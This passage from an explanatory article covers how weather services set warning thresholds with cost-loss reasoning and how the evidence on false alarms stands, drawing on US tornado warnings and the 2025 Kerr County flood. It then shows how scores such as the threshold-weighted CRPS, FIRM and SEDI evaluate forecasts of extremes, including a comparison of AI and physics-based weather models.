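The ratio C/L is the cost-loss ratio. With C = 1 and L = 50, it is 2%. Over 100 days that each have a 2% chance of a flood, warning every day costs 100 units, and never warning also costs 2 × 50 = 100 units on average. At this threshold, issuing warnings is no more expensive than not issuing them, even though an average of 98 out of 100 are false alarms.

The share of false alarms among all warnings is lower, because some warnings concern much likelier events. Suppose a service has calibrated probabilities for 1,350 storms, of which 100 produce a flood:

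- 1,000 storms have a 2% chance of a flood, and 20 produce one.
- 200 have a 10% chance, and 20 produce one.
- 100 have a 30% chance, and 30 produce one.
- 50 have a 60% chance, and 30 produce one.

| Warn at or above | Warnings | Floods warned of | False alarms among warnings | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,350 | 100 of 100 | 93% | 1,350 |
| 10% | 350 | 80 of 100 | 77% | 1,350 |
| 30% | 150 | 60 of 100 | 60% | 2,150 |
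| 60% | 50 | 30 of 100 | 40% | 3,550 |

The top two rows have the same cost because 2% is the break-even point. A service that judged itself only by false alarms would choose the bottom row, which has the fewest but is by far the most expensive.

The rule depends on calibration. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, notes that probability forecasts don't deliver their full value unless they are reliable, and that they may need correcting to become so. Calibration is hard to check at low probabilities. After 500 forecasts of 2%, a service should expect ten events, give or take about three. If it has seen seven, the true risk could easily be 2% or 1%, and with C/L at 2% it can't be sure that the warnings were worthwhile.

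### What the rule and the generator can each express

The cost-loss rule treats a miss and a false alarm differently, whatever the size of the forecast error. A convex generator applied to that size can't make this distinction.

The generator also lowers high probabilities, for instance from 90% to 68% with the squared Brier score. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 80% would act on the honest forecast of 90% but not on the lowered one of 68%.

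But the basic cost-loss rule minimises the expected total, so it can't express aversion to risk. A convex generator can, and it does no harm to the probabilities if the service applies it to the costs of the decision instead of the forecaster's score. The rule then becomes

p > u(C)/u(L)

With C = 1, L = 50 and u(x) = x^1.1, the threshold falls from 2% to about 1.4%. With u(x) = x², it falls to 0.04%, or one chance in 2,500. The forecaster states the same probability in each case, and anyone who disagrees with the service's attitude to risk can apply a different threshold. (If L is a number of lives, the objection about counting harm twice still applies.)

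### Why one threshold can't serve everyone

Users differ in how much protection costs them and how much it saves them. The working group's invented year of rain forecasts, with 82 hits, 23 misses and 38 false alarms in 365 days, shows how much this matters. Suppose three users each lose 100 units if it rains when they are unprotected, but pay different amounts for protection.

| Cost of protection | Follow the forecasts | Protect every day | Never protect | Perfect forecasts |
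|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,900 | 1,825 | 10,500 | 525 |
| 30 | 5,900 | 10,950 | 10,500 | 3,150 |
| 70 | 10,700 | 25,550 | 10,500 | 7,350 |

The forecasts are valuable to the user in the middle row. The other two users would do better to ignore them, one by protecting every day and the other by never protecting.

ECMWF expresses this as potential economic value, which is the saving from the forecasts divided by the saving from perfect ones. Both savings are measured against the better of two fixed policies, always protecting or never protecting. The value is (10,500 − 5,900)/(10,500 − 3,150) = 0.63 for the middle user and negative for the other two. ECMWF explains that the value cannot exceed 1, and that a user should go back to the fixed policy if it is below 0.

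Probability forecasts help because each user can choose how likely a storm must be before they act. A user with cheap protection can act when only a few members of the ensemble predict a storm, while one with expensive protection can wait until most of them do. In ECMWF's comparison, decisions based on its ensemble had greater value than those based on its single high-resolution forecast at every cost-loss ratio.

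A weather service has to use one probability threshold for everyone who receives a public warning. To minimize total harm, it should set that threshold at the total disruption the warning causes divided by the total loss it could prevent. Suppose a county has 1,000 people camping by a river and 9,000 people living on hills. A flood warning causes each of them 1 unit of disruption. If the flood comes, the warning saves each camper 50 units and saves the people on the hills nothing. The threshold for warning the whole county is 10,000/50,000 = 20%. If the service can warn the campers alone, the threshold is 1,000/50,000 = 2%. Warning a smaller area therefore lets the service warn much earlier, while it still thinks a disaster is unlikely.

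### When some people don't respond

So far, a warning has prevented the whole of L. In practice some people don't hear it, and others hear it and carry on. If a warning prevents only a share r of the loss, its expected cost is C + (1 − r)pL, and the expected cost without it is still pL. The warning is worthwhile when

p > C/(rL)

With C = 1 and L = 50, the threshold is 2.2% when r is 0.9 and 4% when r is 0.5, so it stays low even after a large fall in response. To justify waiting until the probability reached 25%, r would have to fall to 0.08.

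This formula assumes that C stays the same however few people respond, which is true when C is the cost of closing roads or calling out crews. If C is mainly the time people spend sheltering, it falls in proportion to r, because people who ignore the warning lose no time. The threshold then stays at 2%.

False alarms matter more if they are the reason people don't respond, because fewer of them would make every later warning more effective. In the example of the 1,350 storms, suppose that only half of the preventable loss is prevented when 77% of warnings are false alarms. The total cost of warning at 10% is then

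350 + 5,000 − 80 × 0.5 × 50 = 3,350

where 5,000 is the loss from all 100 floods without any warnings. Warning at 30% instead gives up 20 of the 80 detected floods, but it also lowers the share of false alarms to 60%. If this raises r from 0.5 to above 0.6, the higher threshold has the lower total cost. If response doesn't change, the higher threshold costs 300 units more. The choice between them thus depends on how strongly people react to false alarms.

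### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Many people who work in weather safety believe that false alarms weaken the public's response to later warnings, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter note that intuition and theory both predict this effect, but that researchers had found little evidence of it. The false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows, differs between parts of the United States, and Simmons and Sutter tested whether these differences helped to explain casualties from tornadoes since 1986.

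In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons explains that a tornado is more likely to kill people if it strikes an area with an above-average rate of false alarms.

This study has the advantage of measuring deaths and injuries rather than what people say they would do. But it doesn't measure whether anyone ignored a warning, and places with many false alarms may differ in other ways. For example, areas where radar covers the lower part of a storm tend to have fewer false alarms and more detected tornadoes. Unless the analysis fully accounts for this, some of the deaths it links to false alarms could be due to missed or late warnings.

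Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, reached a different conclusion using four surveys of residents of the southeastern United States, with 4,162 responses in total. They compared what residents reported with the record of warnings in their counties. Neither the county's actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people took protective action.

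Residents' estimates of the false-alarm ratio did not correlate with the true figure for their county, and they thought warnings were more accurate than they were. About three quarters of US tornado warnings were false alarms at the time, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?*. Surprisingly, people who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

That last result is hard to interpret as cause and effect. People who pay close attention to the weather may both notice more false alarms and shelter more often. Surveys also rely on what people say they do, which can differ from what they do during a warning. Still, the finding about residents' beliefs is a problem for the simplest version of the cry-wolf argument, in which people keep a rough count of false alarms and lose trust as it rises. If Simmons and Sutter are right, the effect may work differently, perhaps through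 local broadcasters and officials who do know the record, or through a few memorable false alarms.

The two studies don't show how much response would improve if a service issued fewer warnings. A service that raises its threshold for this reason will certainly detect fewer events, and response may not improve.

### US tornado warnings after 2011

The US National Weather Service has both raised and lowered its threshold for issuing warnings. Glahn (2005) summarises a 2004 study in which Harold Brooks concluded that the quality of tornado warnings was roughly constant through most of the 1990s, and that forecasters had become more willing to warn. Detection rose, with a small increase in false alarms.

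In 2005, the National Weather Service missed its target for false alarms. It explained that with the technology it had, detecting more tornadoes meant more false alarms. It added that emergency managers and the media found the false alarms "tolerable" in return for longer notice and better detection.

The trade-off between detecting tornadoes and avoiding false alarms reversed after 2011. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service*, examined tornado warnings up to fiscal year 2022 for the Commerce Department's inspector general. They found that detection and lead time, the notice people get before a tornado arrives, both declined, while the false-alarm ratio improved slightly. The service met its false-alarm goal in 9 of 12 years but consistently missed its goals for detection and lead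 time.

| | FY2003 | FY2004 | FY2005 | Goal reported in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes detected | 79% | 75% | 75% | at least 72% |
| False alarms among warnings | 76% | 74% | 77% | at most 71% |
| Lead time | 13 min | 13 min | 13 min | at least 13 min |

The older figures come from the National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President’s Budget*. We can't compare them directly with the current goals, because the service changed how it issues and scores warnings in October 2007. It now draws an outline around the storm's likely path instead of warning whole counties, and it scores each minute of a tornado separately.

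Bewley and colleagues couldn't determine why detection fell. The most likely explanation is that forecasters waited for stronger evidence before warning because they wanted to reduce false alarms after the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011, including the one that hit Joplin, Missouri. Bewley and colleagues cite Brooks and Correia's *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (2018) for this explanation. The Christian Science Monitor also reported that skill hadn't changed but the threshold for a warning had risen. Forecasters also began issuing shorter warnings in 2012, which contributed to the lower false-alarm ratio.

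If skill is unchanged, false alarms can fall only if detections fall too, as they do from one row to the next in the table of 1,350 storms. When both fall, the drop in false alarms is not evidence of better forecasting. Simmons sees merit in the change despite the risk of missing tornadoes, a view consistent with his findings on casualties. But Bewley and colleagues found that the service has no data on how the public responds to its messages, so it can't tell whether fewer false alarms made people more likely to take shelter.

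#### Severe tornadoes and the official lead time

The averages also combine weak tornadoes with severe ones. The service reported about 1,400 tornadoes a year between fiscal years 2008 and 2022, of which 44 were rated EF3 or higher, the ratings for severe to devastating damage. It has met its lead-time goal for those stronger tornadoes since 2008, but the weaker ones pull the average below the goal. Someone who sees only the average could therefore think the service handles disasters worse than it does.

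Another flaw in the official lead time is that it can be positive even when the warning comes after the tornado touches down. In December 2022, a tornado near Dallas was on the ground for 16 minutes, and the warning came 7 minutes after it touched down. Someone in its path at the start had no notice, but the official lead time is 2.65 minutes because the service averages over every minute of the tornado's life, and places further along the path did get some notice. Since 2017, this method has given a figure about 0.85 minutes, or 12%, higher than measuring from the moment the tornado forms. The service's public website describes measuring from formation but reports the averaged figure.

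### Rating likelihood against impact

A yes-or-no warning must use the same threshold for all events, from minor to catastrophic. Some weather services instead rate an event's likelihood and impact separately, then combine the two ratings.

The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, issues yellow, amber and red warnings. According to its *Weather warnings guide*, the colour depends on both the impact the weather may have and how likely that impact is. Forecasters use a grid called the impact-likelihood matrix, and the Met Office includes it with every warning so that people can see why the warning has that colour.

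The cost-loss rule explains why such a grid makes sense: a more severe impact means a larger L, which lowers the probability at which a warning becomes worthwhile. Suppose a basic warning costs 1 unit and prevents 2 units of loss if the impact is low, 20 if medium and 200 if severe. The table shows the expected loss prevented, with invented colour boundaries at 1, 10 and 100.

| Likelihood | Low impact | Medium impact | Severe impact |
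|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 (none) | 0.2 (none) | 2 (yellow) |
| 10% | 0.2 (none) | 2 (yellow) | 20 (amber) |
| 60% | 1.2 (yellow) | 12 (amber) | 120 (red) |

A high-impact event gets a warning even at a 1% probability, while a low-impact event doesn't get one at 10%. Red and amber warnings need a higher expected benefit because they lead people to take more expensive precautions, such as cancelling trains or closing schools.

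A forecaster who rates impact also has to consider who will be exposed to the weather. The same 30 mm of rain could get a higher rating over a city at rush hour than over empty moorland.

One colour can describe very different situations, which is a weakness of the system. The three yellow cells in the table include both a likely nuisance and an unlikely disaster. The Gazette, a local newspaper, tells its readers that most yellow warnings mean people can carry on with their day, but some mean that extreme weather could affect most people, though forecasters are much less certain about it. Someone who has learned from the first kind to ignore yellow warnings will also ignore the second. The Met Office therefore tells people to read each warning and not just look at its colour. r also depends on how many people do so.

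### The cost of warning too many people

County-wide tornado warnings take up the time of people who are in no danger. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent an average of 234 million hours a year under such warnings between 1996 and 2004, and values this time at $2.7 billion a year, or about $11.50 an hour.

At $9.5 million per life, the figure that Shrader and colleagues used for deaths from heat and cold, $2.7 billion equals about 280 lives a year. If people had lost all those hours, the warnings would have had to prevent that many deaths every year to be worth their cost, leaving aside injuries. But people who slept through a warning or ignored it lost no time, so the true cost was probably lower.

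A tornado damages a narrow strip of land, so a warning for an entire county mostly reaches people whom the tornado will miss, even when the forecast is right. The change from county-wide warnings to storm-based outlines in 2007 reduced the number of people warned unnecessarily, without requiring forecasters to wait longer before warning.

### A late warning in Texas

On 4 July 2025, a flash flood on the Guadalupe River in central Texas killed at least 135 people, 117 of them in Kerr County. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) reconstructs what forecasters did and when. Hunt is a small community on the upper river, and Kerrville is a town about 9.5 miles downstream.

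| Time | What happened | Alert sent to phones? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July, 1:18 p.m. | Flood watch for eight counties | No |
| 4 July, 1:14 a.m. | Flash flood warning for an area including Hunt | Yes |
| About 3:00 a.m. | River reaches flood stage at Hunt | |
| 3:33 a.m. | River flood warning for Kerrville | No |
| 4:03 a.m. | Flash flood emergency for the Hunt area | Yes |
| 5:10 a.m. | River reaches 37.5 feet at Hunt, the last reading | |
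| 5:34 a.m. | Flash flood emergency from Hunt through Kerrville | Yes |
| About 6:00 a.m. | River reaches flood stage at Kerrville | |

People in Hunt had 106 minutes between the first phone alert and the flood. People in Kerrville had 26 minutes, although the water reached them three hours after it reached Hunt. The National Weather Service aims for an average of at least 65 minutes.

#### What the forecasters got wrong

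The forecasters expected too little rain. At 1:14 a.m., they reported that 1 to 2 inches had fallen and that another 1 to 3 were possible. By 3:35 a.m., between 4 and 8 inches had fallen. At 3:19 a.m., they forecast only moderate flooding at Hunt, and they didn't raise this to major flooding until 4:00. Nim Kidd, the head of the Texas Division of Emergency Management, complained that the forecasts his agency received had never included the amount of rain that fell there (OPB, 2025).

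Forecasters did see signs of danger the evening before. According to the Kerr County Lead, a local news site, a forecaster at the national Weather Prediction Center wrote to colleagues in Texas at 7:10 p.m. about "concerning trends" that could bring more than 3 inches of rain an hour. The local office had already issued the flood watch. A watch works like a warning with a low threshold, since it means flooding is possible but not certain.

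No gauge measures the river's south fork above Hunt, so forecasters also couldn't watch the flood form there. They tried to get reports from the county, but couldn't reach the sheriff's office until 4:32 a.m. or the emergency management coordinator until 6:19 a.m. They declared the emergency at 4:03 a.m. based on radar and rain gauges.

#### What people didn't hear

In Kerrville, the bigger problem was that the forecast didn't reach people's phones, which a better rainfall forecast wouldn't have fixed. By 3:33 a.m., forecasters expected the river to flood there, but the service's systems don't send river flood warnings to phones or broadcast them on television, radio or weather radio. If an alert had gone to phones at 3:33, Kerrville would have had about 147 minutes' notice instead of 26, although the alert would have described the flooding as moderate.

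In Hunt, the alert arrived in time but looked routine. The lowest level of flash flood warning isn't sent to phones. Because its area floods so often, the local office had decided to label all its flash flood warnings as a "considerable" or "catastrophic" threat so that phones would receive every one. This avoids missed alerts, but an ordinary flash flood and a very dangerous one can then produce the same message. The phone texts of 1:14 and 3:35 a.m. were identical except for when the warning would end. The 4:03 text used the word "emergency", but only the longer version, which people had to look up or hear on the radio, told them to seek higher ground immediately.

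At Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp about 5 miles upstream of Hunt, 25 campers and two counsellors died. KSAT's *State investigators issue final Camp Mystic report detailing cascading failures* (2026) reports the findings of two investigators hired by the Texas Legislature. The camp had no written emergency plan that met the state's requirements, and the instructions in its cabins were to shelter in place. Its leaders had taken the counsellors' phones and given them no radios. The investigators believe that probably nobody there was following the weather that night except the camp's director, who also died. He called his son for help shortly after 3 a.m. The investigators concluded that the campers could have moved to higher ground between the 1:14 warning and that call.

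The cost-loss ratio, r, was close to zero at the camp. A lower threshold would have produced an earlier warning, but the counsellors would have had no way to receive it. They never received any warning, so repeated false alarms don't explain what happened.

Six of the local forecast office's 27 positions were vacant, including that of the meteorologist responsible for working with local officials. Scripps News quotes Senator Chuck Schumer, who blamed staff cuts and said the review had confirmed his fears. The office's staff told the reviewers that the vacancies didn't affect their work that night, but the review doesn't test this claim.

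#### The dispute over the average

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the weather service's parent agency, objected to how the reviewers had used the 65-minute goal, pointing out that it is an average over all flash flood warnings and was never meant for a single event. It added that the office's lead time averaged 99 minutes over 43 flash floods between 2 and 6 July.

The Office of Inspector General replied that one average would hide the difference between communities that had plenty of notice and those that had very little. By its figures, Hunt had 106 minutes of notice and Kerrville had 26. The average is 66 minutes, which meets the goal.

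## Checking forecasts of extremes without rewarding exaggeration

After a disaster, people look up what each forecaster said beforehand and give the most credit to whoever gave the clearest warning. This rewards forecasters for predicting disaster all the time. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named the problem and compared ways to avoid it.

Suppose a river floods on one day in 100. An honest forecaster gives a 20% chance of a flood on five days and 0% on the other 95, and the flood comes on one of the five. Her rival says 100% every day. The table shows their total Brier scores.

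| Days scored | Honest forecaster | Rival | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flood day | 0.64 | 0 | Rival |
| The other 99 days | 0.16 | 99 | Honest forecaster |
| All 100 days | 0.80 | 99 | Honest forecaster |

On the flood day alone, the rival has a perfect score. Over the full record, his total loss is more than 100 times hers. Even if we counted the flood day 100 times as heavily as the others, her loss would still be lower, at 64 to his 99. He would win only if we counted it more than about 155 times as heavily, or left out the quiet days, when all his false alarms occurred.

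### Why scoring only the disasters fails

Scoring only the disasters is an extreme case of weighting forecasts by their outcome. Suppose we multiply a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y, and the forecaster believes that the outcomes have the density g. Lerch and colleagues give the density that minimises her expected score:

f(y) = w(y)g(y) / ∫ w(z)g(z) dz

If we score only outcomes above some level r, we give those outcomes a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. A forecaster then gets her best expected score by putting all her probability above r, however unlikely she thinks such an outcome is. Forecasts of a single number have the same problem. If a river averages 6 metres when it floods, and we score only floods by squared error, she does best by forecasting 6 metres every day.

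Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1, where one third of the variance was predictable. The "perfect" forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance. The "extremist" had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast. Over all cases, the average error was 0.64 for the perfect forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist had the smaller average error, 1.16 compared with 1.35.

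When the outcomes were highly predictable, the perfect forecaster won on the extreme cases too. The test is therefore most misleading for disasters that are hard to predict, such as earthquakes. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in 2009, an Italian court tried six scientists for not warning the public and convicted them, along with an official, of involuntary manslaughter. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

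The test can also give absurd results with real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US inflation on the roughly 10% of quarters when inflation was highest. All four seemed to predict inflation four quarters ahead better than inflation in the current quarter.

It is safe to group cases by what the forecaster said. On the five days when the honest forecaster said 20%, there was one flood, which matches her forecast. On the 100 days when her rival said 100%, there was also one flood, so his forecasts were clearly far too high. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting forecasts by outcome biases the evaluation, even if nobody discards any cases. The Joint Working Group's suggestion to group cases by the intensity of what happened therefore needs care. In the earlier temperature example, a perfect forecast of the mean was right on average on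 days when it predicted 10 degrees above normal, but it was on average 3.6 degrees too cool on days that turned out 10 degrees above normal.

### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up a Brier score for every threshold and lets us emphasise extremes while still scoring the quiet days. For a forecast of a single number, it equals the size of the error.

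The threshold-weighted CRPS, which also served as a training loss, can count only the thresholds above a chosen level t:

twCRPS = ∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

As before, F(z) is the stated probability that the outcome y is no higher than z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is no higher than z and 0 otherwise. The choice of t doesn't depend on the outcome, so every day counts toward the forecaster's loss. If a day turns out dry, any probability she gave to extreme rain still adds to that loss.

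Suppose that on each of ten days a forecaster gives a 70% chance of 20 mm of rain, a 20% chance of 60 mm and a 10% chance of 100 mm, and that 20 mm falls on seven of the days, 60 mm on two and 100 mm on one. A second forecaster predicts 100 mm every day. We set t at 50 mm.

| Rain that fell | Days | Honest forecaster's daily loss | Rival's daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm | 7 | 1.3 | 50 |
| 60 mm | 2 | 5.3 | 40 |
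| 100 mm | 1 | 37.3 | 0 |
| Total over ten days | 10 | 57 | 430 |

On the day with 100 mm, for example, her F is 0.7 between 50 and 60 mm and 0.9 between 60 and 100 mm, so her loss is 0.7² × 10 + 0.9² × 40 = 37.3. The rival again wins on the worst day and loses badly overall. (There is a shortcut for forecasts given as ensembles. We replace every value below t with t, in both the forecast and the outcome, and calculate the ordinary CRPS.)

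This score can't distinguish two forecasts that agree above t but differ below it. It should therefore supplement the ordinary CRPS, not replace it.

### Scoring a single number

Many weather models produce one number instead of a distribution. A score for such forecasts is consistent if its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the quantity we asked for, such as the mean or a particular quantile. Squared error is consistent for the mean, but not when it is computed only on extreme days.

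In 2022, Robert Taggart published a version of squared error that emphasises values above t and remains consistent for the mean. With x as the forecast and y as the outcome, it gives these losses:

| Case | Loss |
|---|---|
| Both above t | (x − y)² |
| Miss (only the outcome is above t) | (y − t)² |
| False alarm (only the forecast is above t) | (x − t)² + 2(x − t)(t − y) |
| Neither above t | 0 |

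When t is 35 degrees, the loss is 4 if the forecast is 33 and the temperature reaches 37, but 12 if the forecast is 37 and the temperature reaches 33. Biegert and colleagues point out this three-to-one ratio and warn against reading it as a ratio of real costs. A forecaster choosing between 33 and 37 would do best to say 37 only if she thought its probability was above 75%. This is a poor incentive for a heat warning service, where a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm.

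Such a service can instead ask for a high quantile, as in the newsboy problem. It then needs a score that is consistent for that quantile.

### A score for tiered warnings

Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, developed a score of this kind at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. They call it FIRM, for Fixed Risk Multicategory. The warning service chooses three things before it sees any results:

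- the thresholds that separate the warning levels
- a weight w for each threshold, which is larger where errors matter more
- a number α between 0 and 1, which sets the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm at α/(1 − α)

The penalty at a threshold with weight w is αw for a miss and (1 − α)w for a false alarm. If a forecast is on the wrong side of several thresholds, we add up the penalties. The researchers' example uses rain thresholds of 50 and 100 mm, weights of 1 and 4, and α = 0.75, so the penalty for a miss is three times that for a false alarm at the same threshold.

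| Warning issued | Up to 50 mm fell | 50–100 mm fell | Over 100 mm fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Heavy rain | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| Very heavy rain | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |

A forecaster minimises her expected penalty by issuing the highest warning whose threshold she thinks has more than a 25% chance of being passed. In general, the required probability is 1 − α. When there is only one threshold, this is the cost-loss rule, and 1 − α equals C/L.

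Always predicting disaster scores worse than honest forecasting here, even with α = 0.98, which penalizes a miss 49 times as heavily as a false alarm. Over the 100 days with one flood, the rival who warns every day has a penalty of 99 × 0.02 = 1.98. The honest forecaster warns only on her five 20% days and has a penalty of 4 × 0.02 = 0.08.

#### Two sets of rain forecasts

Taggart and colleagues applied the score to 78,713 forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales over two years from April 2019. They compared the bureau's automated forecasts with its official ones, which meteorologists had edited.

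| | Automated | Official |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for misses | 483 | 281 |
| Penalty for false alarms | 72 | 287 |
| Total | 555 | 567 |
| Very heavy rain correctly warned of | 27 of 114 | 65 of 114 |

The totals come from their table of counts. The averages in their text are 2–3% higher, but the order is the same. The difference between the two totals isn't statistically significant, even though the automated forecasts missed too much heavy rain and the official ones warned of it too often. After correcting both biases, the researchers found the official forecasts slightly better.

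Common alternatives, such as targets for detection and false alarm rates, can give forecasters bad incentives. The bureau's targets for fire weather warnings were to detect at least 70% of events and keep false alarms to at most 40% of warnings. Suppose that late in the year a forecaster has detected well over 70% of events, but more than 40% of her warnings were false alarms. Taggart and colleagues note that her best strategy for meeting both targets is then to warn only when she is nearly certain, however dangerous the event could be. The US goals for tornado warnings also combine a minimum detection rate with a maximum false alarm rate.

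FIRM counts 101 mm as a full miss if the forecast was for no more than 100 mm. An extended version reduces the penalty if the outcome was within a chosen distance of the threshold. Neither version determines α, which should depend on the harm and on how people respond to warnings. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) provides consistent scores for warnings that combine likelihood and severity, and illustrates its framework with heavy rain from Tropical Cyclone Jasper in Queensland.

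### How the choice of score reversed a ranking

The October 2026 study by Biegert and colleagues shows how much the choice of score can matter. It used the 2022 forecasts described earlier, from the physics-based model HRES and the AI models GraphCast, Aurora and Pangu-Weather. The researchers tested all four models on the same heat, cold and wind records and changed only the score.

| Score | Treatment of false alarms | Result |
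|---|---|---|
| Squared error, only where a record was broken | Not counted | HRES generally best for all three kinds of record and all lead times, Pangu-Weather worst |
| Taggart's threshold-weighted squared error | Up to three times the loss of an equal miss, or more | Aurora generally best, HRES much worse than all the AI models at longer lead times |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS after recalibration | Counted after removing each model's bias | No consistent winner, Pangu-Weather generally worst |

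For the last score, the researchers turned each single-number forecast into a distribution, based on what had happened after similar forecasts from the same model. They fitted this correction to the same data they used for the test, so the score measures the information in a model's forecasts, not how useful the raw forecasts would have been to a user.

HRES went from best to worst because it forecast records far more often than the AI models. False alarms made up 65–86% of its threshold-weighted squared error, depending on the kind of record, while misses made up 57–82% of Aurora's. Biegert and colleagues split this score into a part for information and a part for poor calibration. The models' forecasts contained roughly similar amounts of information about extremes, and most of the difference in their scores came from calibration.

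This helps explain why the earlier studies disagreed. Zhang and others scored forecasts only when records were broken, and their results favoured physics-based models. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* used the recalibrated score on forecasts from 2020 and found that the AI models GraphCast and FuXi did best in most settings. The ranking hardly changed as the threshold became more extreme.

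A service that knows how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can use the study's counts to choose between HRES and Aurora. For every 100 heat records, HRES had 47 misses and 99 false alarms, while Aurora had 73 misses and 11 false alarms. Choosing HRES avoids 26 misses but adds 88 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. For cold and wind records, the break-even ratio is about 2. A service that warns at a probability of 20% treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, so it would have done better with the raw forecasts from HRES. But it might do better still by correcting Aurora's tendency to forecast too few records.

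The study covers only one year, and its estimates of the actual weather are closely tied to HRES, which may favour that model. Its confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they assume that scores at neighbouring places and times are independent.

### What SEDI adds

Forecasters often summarise yes-or-no forecasts with the critical success index (CSI), which is hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. Ferro and Stephenson (2011) explain in *Extremal Dependence Indices* that most traditional measures approach a trivial value as events become rarer. The CSI approaches zero, so even good forecasts of very rare events can look worthless.

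The symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI) avoids this. It uses the hit rate H, the share of events that forecasters predicted, and the false alarm rate F, the share of days without an event on which they predicted one. (F differs from the false-alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that were wrong.)

SEDI = ln[F(1 − H) / (H(1 − F))] / ln[FH(1 − F)(1 − H)]

A perfect forecast scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. The forecasters in the table predict half of all events over 10,000 days and give false alarms on 1% of the days without an event.

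| | 1,000 events | 10 events |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 500 | 5 |
| False alarms | 90 | 100 |
| CSI | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| SEDI | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms among warnings | 15% | 95% |

SEDI stays the same because the forecasters distinguish events from other days equally well in both cases. This makes it useful for comparing skill at common and rare thresholds. *FuXi-Extreme* (2023) uses it to evaluate an AI model's forecasts of extremes, with thresholds that suit each place and time of year.

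But 95% of the warnings in the last column are false alarms, and SEDI doesn't show this. It also leaves out costs, so a service can't use it to judge whether the warnings are worth issuing. Nor does it account for severity, since 101 mm and 300 mm count equally as hits above a threshold of 100 mm.

A higher SEDI can also come from forecasting the event more often. In the New South Wales data, SEDI is 0.85 for the official forecasts of very heavy rain and 0.71 for the automated ones. The official forecasts predicted such rain 1.9 times as often as it fell, compared with 0.4 times for the automated ones. This ratio, the frequency bias, should be reported with any SEDI value, as it is in *PARDIG* (2026), a study of rainfall estimates from satellites. Ferro and Stephenson describe their indices as harder to manipulate than earlier ones, not as impossible to manipulate. A forecaster could get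 the best value of one earlier score by always predicting the event.

The CSI also mixes skill and bias. *A Free Knob* (Munim, Saiem and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by fitting a correction to each system's output on separate data. The correction can raise all high values, but it can't change which of two places has the higher forecast. If it reproduces part of a difference in CSI, that part isn't evidence that one system locates events better. In satellite images, calibration could explain more of the score as events became rarer.

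### When there are only five events

Suppose a service predicted four of the last five floods. Its hit rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 99%. The lower limit is the hit rate p at which four or more hits in five would happen only 2.5% of the time:

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025, which gives p = 0.28

A service that detects only half of all floods would detect at least four out of five floods almost 19% of the time. Even five hits out of five would be consistent with a true hit rate of 48%. To measure a hit rate of 80% to within about 10 percentage points, we would need roughly 60 independent floods, and five flooded towns on one river may count as a single event.

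Threshold-weighted scores don't solve this problem. Lerch and colleagues simulated tests with only five expected extremes and found that, at very extreme thresholds, the unweighted log loss was much better at identifying the right forecast than the weighted scores. The log loss used the whole record, including the many ordinary cases in which the two forecasts also differed.

A record without any extremes can reward forecasters for understating the risk, which is the opposite of the forecaster's dilemma. If a flood has a 1% chance each year, there is a 90% chance that a ten-year record contains none. Every forecast of a possible flood then counts as a small error, and a forecaster who denied the risk gets the best score. In another simulation by Lerch and colleagues, extremes were more common than a bell curve implies. As the researchers raised the threshold, tests based on two of the weighted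 scores increasingly favoured the bell curve over a better forecast.

#### One storm can decide the comparison

Weighting large errors more heavily worsens the problem of having few events to check. Suppose System A's wind forecasts for five storms are wrong by 3, 3, 3, 3 and 12 m/s, and System B's are wrong by 5 m/s each time.

| Aggregation | A | B | Better | Fifth storm's share of A's total | Better without the fifth storm |
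|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the errors | 24 | 25 | A | 50% | A |
| Sum of the squares | 180 | 125 | B | 80% | A |
| Sum of the fourth powers | 21,060 | 3,125 | B | 98% | A |

With squared errors, B wins only because of the fifth storm. To see how fragile this result is, we can draw five storms at random from the record, allowing repeats, and compare the systems again. The fifth storm is missing from (4/5)⁵ = 33% of such samples, and A wins in all of them. B therefore wins in only 67%, which is weak evidence that B is better.

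The service should keep the storm in the comparison, since it may be the most important case in the record, but it should find out why A failed before choosing B. If A failed because of a fault that its developers have since fixed, the 12 m/s error is only weak evidence of how accurate its next forecast will be.

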